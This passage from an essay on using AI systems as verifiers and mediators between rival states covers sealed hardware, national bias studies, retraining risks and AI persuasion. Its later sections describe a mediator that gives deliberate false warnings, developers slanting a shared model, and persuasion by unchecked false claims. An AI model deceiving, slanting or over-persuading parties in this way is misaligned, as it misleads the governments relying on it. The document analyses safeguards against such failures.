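It is safer to deny the system the means to exceed its mandate. A system without a network connection can't send messages out, and one that holds only a factory's production records can't read the country's war plans. Shumailov and colleagues would also restrict the answers it can give. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The two parties agree on a model and a precise question, and the system can answer only "yes" or "no".

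Tight limits hinder an AI system as much as they hindered the IAEA. A system given only the records of declared factories can't find a secret one. If it reported that a state had broken an agreement without explaining why, the state would have nothing specific to dispute, whereas the IAEA could show North Korea that its plutonium and its waste didn't match. A longer report would allow a proper reply, but it could also reveal more secrets.

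### One answer, then erasure

The ICRC's bargain with captors requires people to keep quiet about what they remember seeing. An AI intermediary might instead be able to erase what it was told. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building a model into hardware that the parties could X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The hardware would sit inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The parties would enter their secrets, read an answer such as a number from 1 to 10, and switch the machine off, which would erase its memory.

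Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about a party's position. Suppose A and B are negotiating over how many missile launchers A may keep. A enters the fewest it would accept, B enters the most it would allow, and the system answers only whether a deal is possible. If A enters 40 and B enters 55, the answer is yes, and A learns that B would allow at least 40. If A could keep trying different numbers, it could find B's exact limit between 1 and 100 with at most seven answers. The parties therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

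Cryptography could handle a comparison this simple without AI. A language model would be useful if A were willing to accept 40 launchers provided that B stopped covering its silos, and B's terms were equally complicated. Both sides would then have to rely on the model and the machine running it.

For now, Shumailov and colleagues would run the model in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer that is meant to hide its contents even from the owner and to prove which software it is running. They acknowledged in January 2025 that the leading AI chips of the time could not keep data in memory confidential or ensure that nothing remained afterwards, so operators would have to isolate the chips and cut the power between uses. Fully proving what is running also requires the developer to share its code and model, which many companies would refuse to do. The arrangement also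 lacks the mathematical proof that cryptography has.

Each side would have to take several things at least partly on faith:

| What a side has to believe | What it can check | What it can't easily rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs the agreed system | The software's fingerprint | A flaw or secret change in the hardware |
| Nothing leaks out | The network connection and the permitted answers | Clues from timing, power use or radio emissions |
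| The other side's data are true | Whether the data are consistent | A complete set of false records |
| The model judges correctly | Its results in past trials | A mistake in an unusual case |
| Nothing remains afterwards | Whether someone cut the power | A copy made earlier |

Petrie and colleagues would like a trusted third party to inspect how rival states develop AI, but think it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would accept. To address the hardware problem, they instead propose a sealed enclosure around each AI chip, with a second processor inside that monitors what goes in and out. A state could use this to prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys that the chip uses to sign its claims.

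They want the design to be fully open to inspection and the enclosure to resist even a highly motivated state. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security. The parties would also have to monitor how the processors and enclosures were made and delivered. Using such a system would reduce the number of people each side must trust with its secrets, though it would also have to trust more engineers and factories with the machine.

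No hardware can prevent false records. If A gives the auditor a complete, consistent set of fake production figures, the sealed chip will process them correctly, just as the IAEA accurately measured the material that Iraq had declared. Forethought suggests that a more ambitious system might one day send robots to visit A's offices and interview its staff. A would then have to consider what the robots might see on the way, as it would with human inspectors.

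Erasure also makes some useful work impossible. A system that kept nothing between prison visits couldn't detect, as ICRC delegates can, that a prisoner had gone missing. Its track record would also be hard to build, because nobody could go back to a secret case and check whether the answer had been right.

The two sides could get around this by each keeping a sealed copy of what it submitted and giving the other a digital fingerprint of that copy. Years later they could open the copies, compare them with evidence that had emerged since, and rerun the same frozen system. But both would have to agree to open them, and a government that had submitted false records would have good reason to refuse.

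## Reciprocity, accountability and national origin in an AI intermediary

The American inspectors at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk could not punish anyone who obstructed them, but their government could, by obstructing the Soviet inspectors in Utah. Reciprocity depended on the parties, who could retaliate, expel the inspectors as the UN Command did in Korea, or leave the agreement.

Governments would still have to hold each other to account if the inspectors were AI systems. A government could shut out an AI system that it caught spying. If the system caught the government cheating, the government would worry about its rival's response, not about the software. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any AI training run above a certain size. The penalties he suggests for a breach, such as tighter inspection or the loss of reciprocal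 market access, are all ones that governments would impose on each other.

### Two AI inspectors or one

Two rivals could each send an AI system to inspect the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union sent people to Votkinsk and Utah. Neither would have to believe that the other's system was unbiased, because each would rely on its own. But each would have to let the other's system read its records, so the fear of leaks would remain.

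Daley thinks better monitoring could make this fear worse. Data that reveal a forbidden training run may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, and a rival can store the data and analyse them again later with better systems. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, partly because every inspection was also a chance to spy. An AI system that read records all day would have many more chances to spy than inspectors who visited a few times a year.

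The Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, offered a way to reduce this fear. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that the observed country could inspect the visitors' aircraft first, or supply its own for them to use. A government could similarly run its rival's AI inspector on its own computers, but the rival would then have more to worry about, because the host would control those computers.

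Alternatively, both sides could use one system, much as most states accept a common inspectorate in the IAEA. Both would get the same findings, which other governments would have more reason to believe. The main fears would then be bias and capture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a mutually trusted AI system could check complex facts without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. It also suggests designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart expected this to be feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for later ones.

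The United States and China would probably find it easier to start with two systems. Each government already knows how to guard its secrets against a foreign inspector, but neither has much experience trusting software from the other's companies.

### Do models side with the country that built them?

The strongest AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, so if the United States and China shared a system, a company from one of the two countries would probably have built it.

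*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on seven disputed topics, collecting 19,712 answers in English and Mandarin. The paper's latest version covers models from 2026. Some models agree with almost anything, so the researchers presented each claim and its reverse. For example, they asked whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then whether it would do more to undermine stability. A model that agreed equally with both scored zero.

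The scale ran from −2, the most pro-Chinese answer, to +2, the most pro-American. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, with an average of −0.75. The American models averaged +0.12, and individual ones fell on both sides of zero. The gap was much larger on some topics than on others:

| Topic | Average of Chinese models | Average of American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −0.68 | +0.82 |
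| Xinjiang | −0.99 | +0.19 |
| South China Sea | −0.94 | +0.14 |
| Belt and Road Initiative | −0.72 | +0.23 |
| Technology and semiconductors | +0.03 | +0.87 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.77 | −0.39 |
| The dollar's dominance | −1.16 | −1.02 |

Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average. Switching to Portuguese changed the answers by only 0.12. According to Guey and colleagues, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's status and found effects of language and origin in the same direction. An AI mediator might therefore favour whichever side chose the working language.

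Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which makes it harder for China to dismiss their finding about Chinese models. But a score of zero doesn't prove a model is fair. Both groups leaned towards China on the dollar, and an impartial judge might do the same if the evidence favoured China.

Other studies show a less consistent pattern. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), a small study with 50 questions, ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek each reflected the views of their home country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean and a Chinese model usually supported their own countries' claims, but a Japanese model was split over islands that Japan and Korea both claim. American models were mostly neutral but favored Japan's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims.

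*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared four models' rankings of countries with a reference meant to be unbiased. All four ranked the United States too high in at least six of seven topic categories and mostly ranked China too low. This is a reason not to assume that American models are neutral, although ranking countries is a different task from judging a dispute.

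### Swapping the countries' names

A model that leans towards one country might still judge both impartially. To test this, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, wrote 61 scenarios in which one country harms another by violating international law, then swapped the countries' names and changed nothing else. They asked seven models that anyone can download to classify the act legally, rate its severity and defend each side. Another AI system scored how differently the models treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15.

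The researchers compared 5,600 pairs of answers. Every model was less consistent about rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. These gaps are more informative than the total scores, because the models' answers also vary when nothing relevant has changed. Rewording a scenario's opening line alone produced an average score of 2.54 for rivals, and swapping the countries added another 1.24.

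The two Qwen models were especially uneven about China. Their scores for pairs that included China were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than for other pairs of rivals, while the difference for every other model was at most 0.55. In 22% of pairs, one Qwen model rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other, for example by objecting that the events had not happened. Abboud and colleagues suggest that the model may have found one version less plausible. A government would still object to an inspector that investigated its conduct but dismissed the same complaint about its rival.

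A Chinese official might distrust the scores because they came from Claude, an American model. But GLM, a Chinese model, ranked the seven models in almost the same order when it was the judge. In the study by Guey and colleagues, an American and a Chinese model also agreed on 98% of the answers that needed a judge. Rival governments might therefore accept a measurement of a shared system's bias if each ran the test with its own judge.

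To check an AI system for national bias, testers can have it judge the same file twice with only the names changed. Nobody could have tested the IAEA this way, and its treatment of Romania and North Korea is hard to compare because the cases differed. The test works best on invented cases, since a real file about a strait or a missile would probably reveal the country even without its name. Swapping names wouldn't address Hale and Gratch's concern that a model's Western outlook could make disputes between cultures worse.

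### Who corrects the model

Bustani lost his job as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and Iran barred inspectors whose reports it disliked. A model has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built or operates it. That company answers mainly to its home government, which may be one of the parties.

The best argument for replacing punishment with correction is that a state can't frighten a model with dismissal or tempt it with a job. If a model misreads a satellite photograph, its developer can retrain it, test the new version on the same photograph, and install that version everywhere. Dismissing a human inspector for the same mistake would not make the next inspector better at reading photographs.

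But retraining can add a bias as well as remove one. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model how to answer users. They asked each model which of two countries had acted more justifiably in various disputes. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about equally likely to choose China or the other country. Afterwards, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

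Six of the seven models shifted towards their maker's country or region, though for Western models this meant a shift away from China. With only seven models, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. The models were also small, and only Qwen ended up strongly pro-Chinese. Still, the Qwen result shows how much a developer can change a model's leanings without starting again from new data.

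Suppose a company's contract to run a shared AI inspector is worth 100, and its home government offers it 50 to slant the system. If the other side has a 30% chance of noticing and cancelling the contract, the company expects to lose 30, so it accepts. If better tests raise the chance to 80%, it expects to lose 80, so it refuses. But a government that can order the company to slant the system doesn't need to offer anything. The risk of losing the contract then deters neither the company nor the government, so the other state has to threaten the government itself, and the parties are again relying on reciprocity.

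A party may also take advice less seriously when the adviser has nothing at stake. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), an AI system's detachment helped it seem neutral, but team members could dismiss its challenges because it wouldn't share responsibility for the outcome. Student projects are very different from diplomacy, but human mediators who go home after the talks face a milder form of the same objection.

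### A mediator trained to prefer peace

Even a model with no national bias could have the problem Kydd identified in human mediators. A developer who trained a mediator to prefer peace above everything else could accidentally create one whose warnings of war nobody had reason to believe.

The developer could instead train the system to give its best estimate of whether side B will fight, regardless of how side A uses that estimate. The system would then have no stake in the outcome, so it would have no reason to lie. A human mediator can promise the same, but side A can test an AI system's honesty on past disputes.

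In the earlier example, B was resolved, and so certain to fight over a large demand, 30% of the time. An honest system would have only about a 0.2% chance of warning A that B was resolved in five random test disputes in a row, so A would soon notice a system that always gave that warning.

Occasional false warnings would be harder to detect. Suppose the system always warns A when B is resolved, but also does so in one in five cases where B is unresolved. Its warnings are right 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%, of the time, so A still does better by heeding them. The risk of war is 5.6%, compared with 7% under an honest system, but A's expected payoff also falls, from 66.8 to 63.4. If A tested the system on 14 disputes in which B had been unresolved, it would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one false warning. A would then have to decide whether the warning was deliberate or a mistake.

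A checkable commitment to truth would therefore solve much of Kydd's problem. But checking it requires good test cases, and archives don't always show whether a government would have fought. The system also needs a source of information about B other than B itself.

Retraining could also undo the commitment. If an honest mediator says that B is likely to back down and B then fights, everyone will notice the mistake, but a false warning that B will fight seldom comes to light. A developer who corrected only the visible mistakes would gradually teach the system to always give the warning.

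### A mediator that persuades too well

A party that believed an AI mediator was honest might still fear how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Each participant had text conversations with a human or an AI system, without being told which.

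In the first experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the British policy questions in advance, and the researchers paid them to prepare. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI system by about 21 pence.

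The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A delegation could therefore accept bad terms because of claims it had no time to check.

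Diplomats may be harder to persuade than these participants, who were talking to strangers about questions on which they had no instructions. Diplomats can also consult experts and wait for their governments to reply. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be of little help to a government whose delegation had already signed an agreement.

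When researchers in the same study limited an AI system to roughly the message length and speed of the coached debaters, it was no more persuasive than they were. As a safeguard, two governments could write similar limits into a mediator's mandate and have a separate program enforce them. Their delegations would then have more time to check what the mediator told them.
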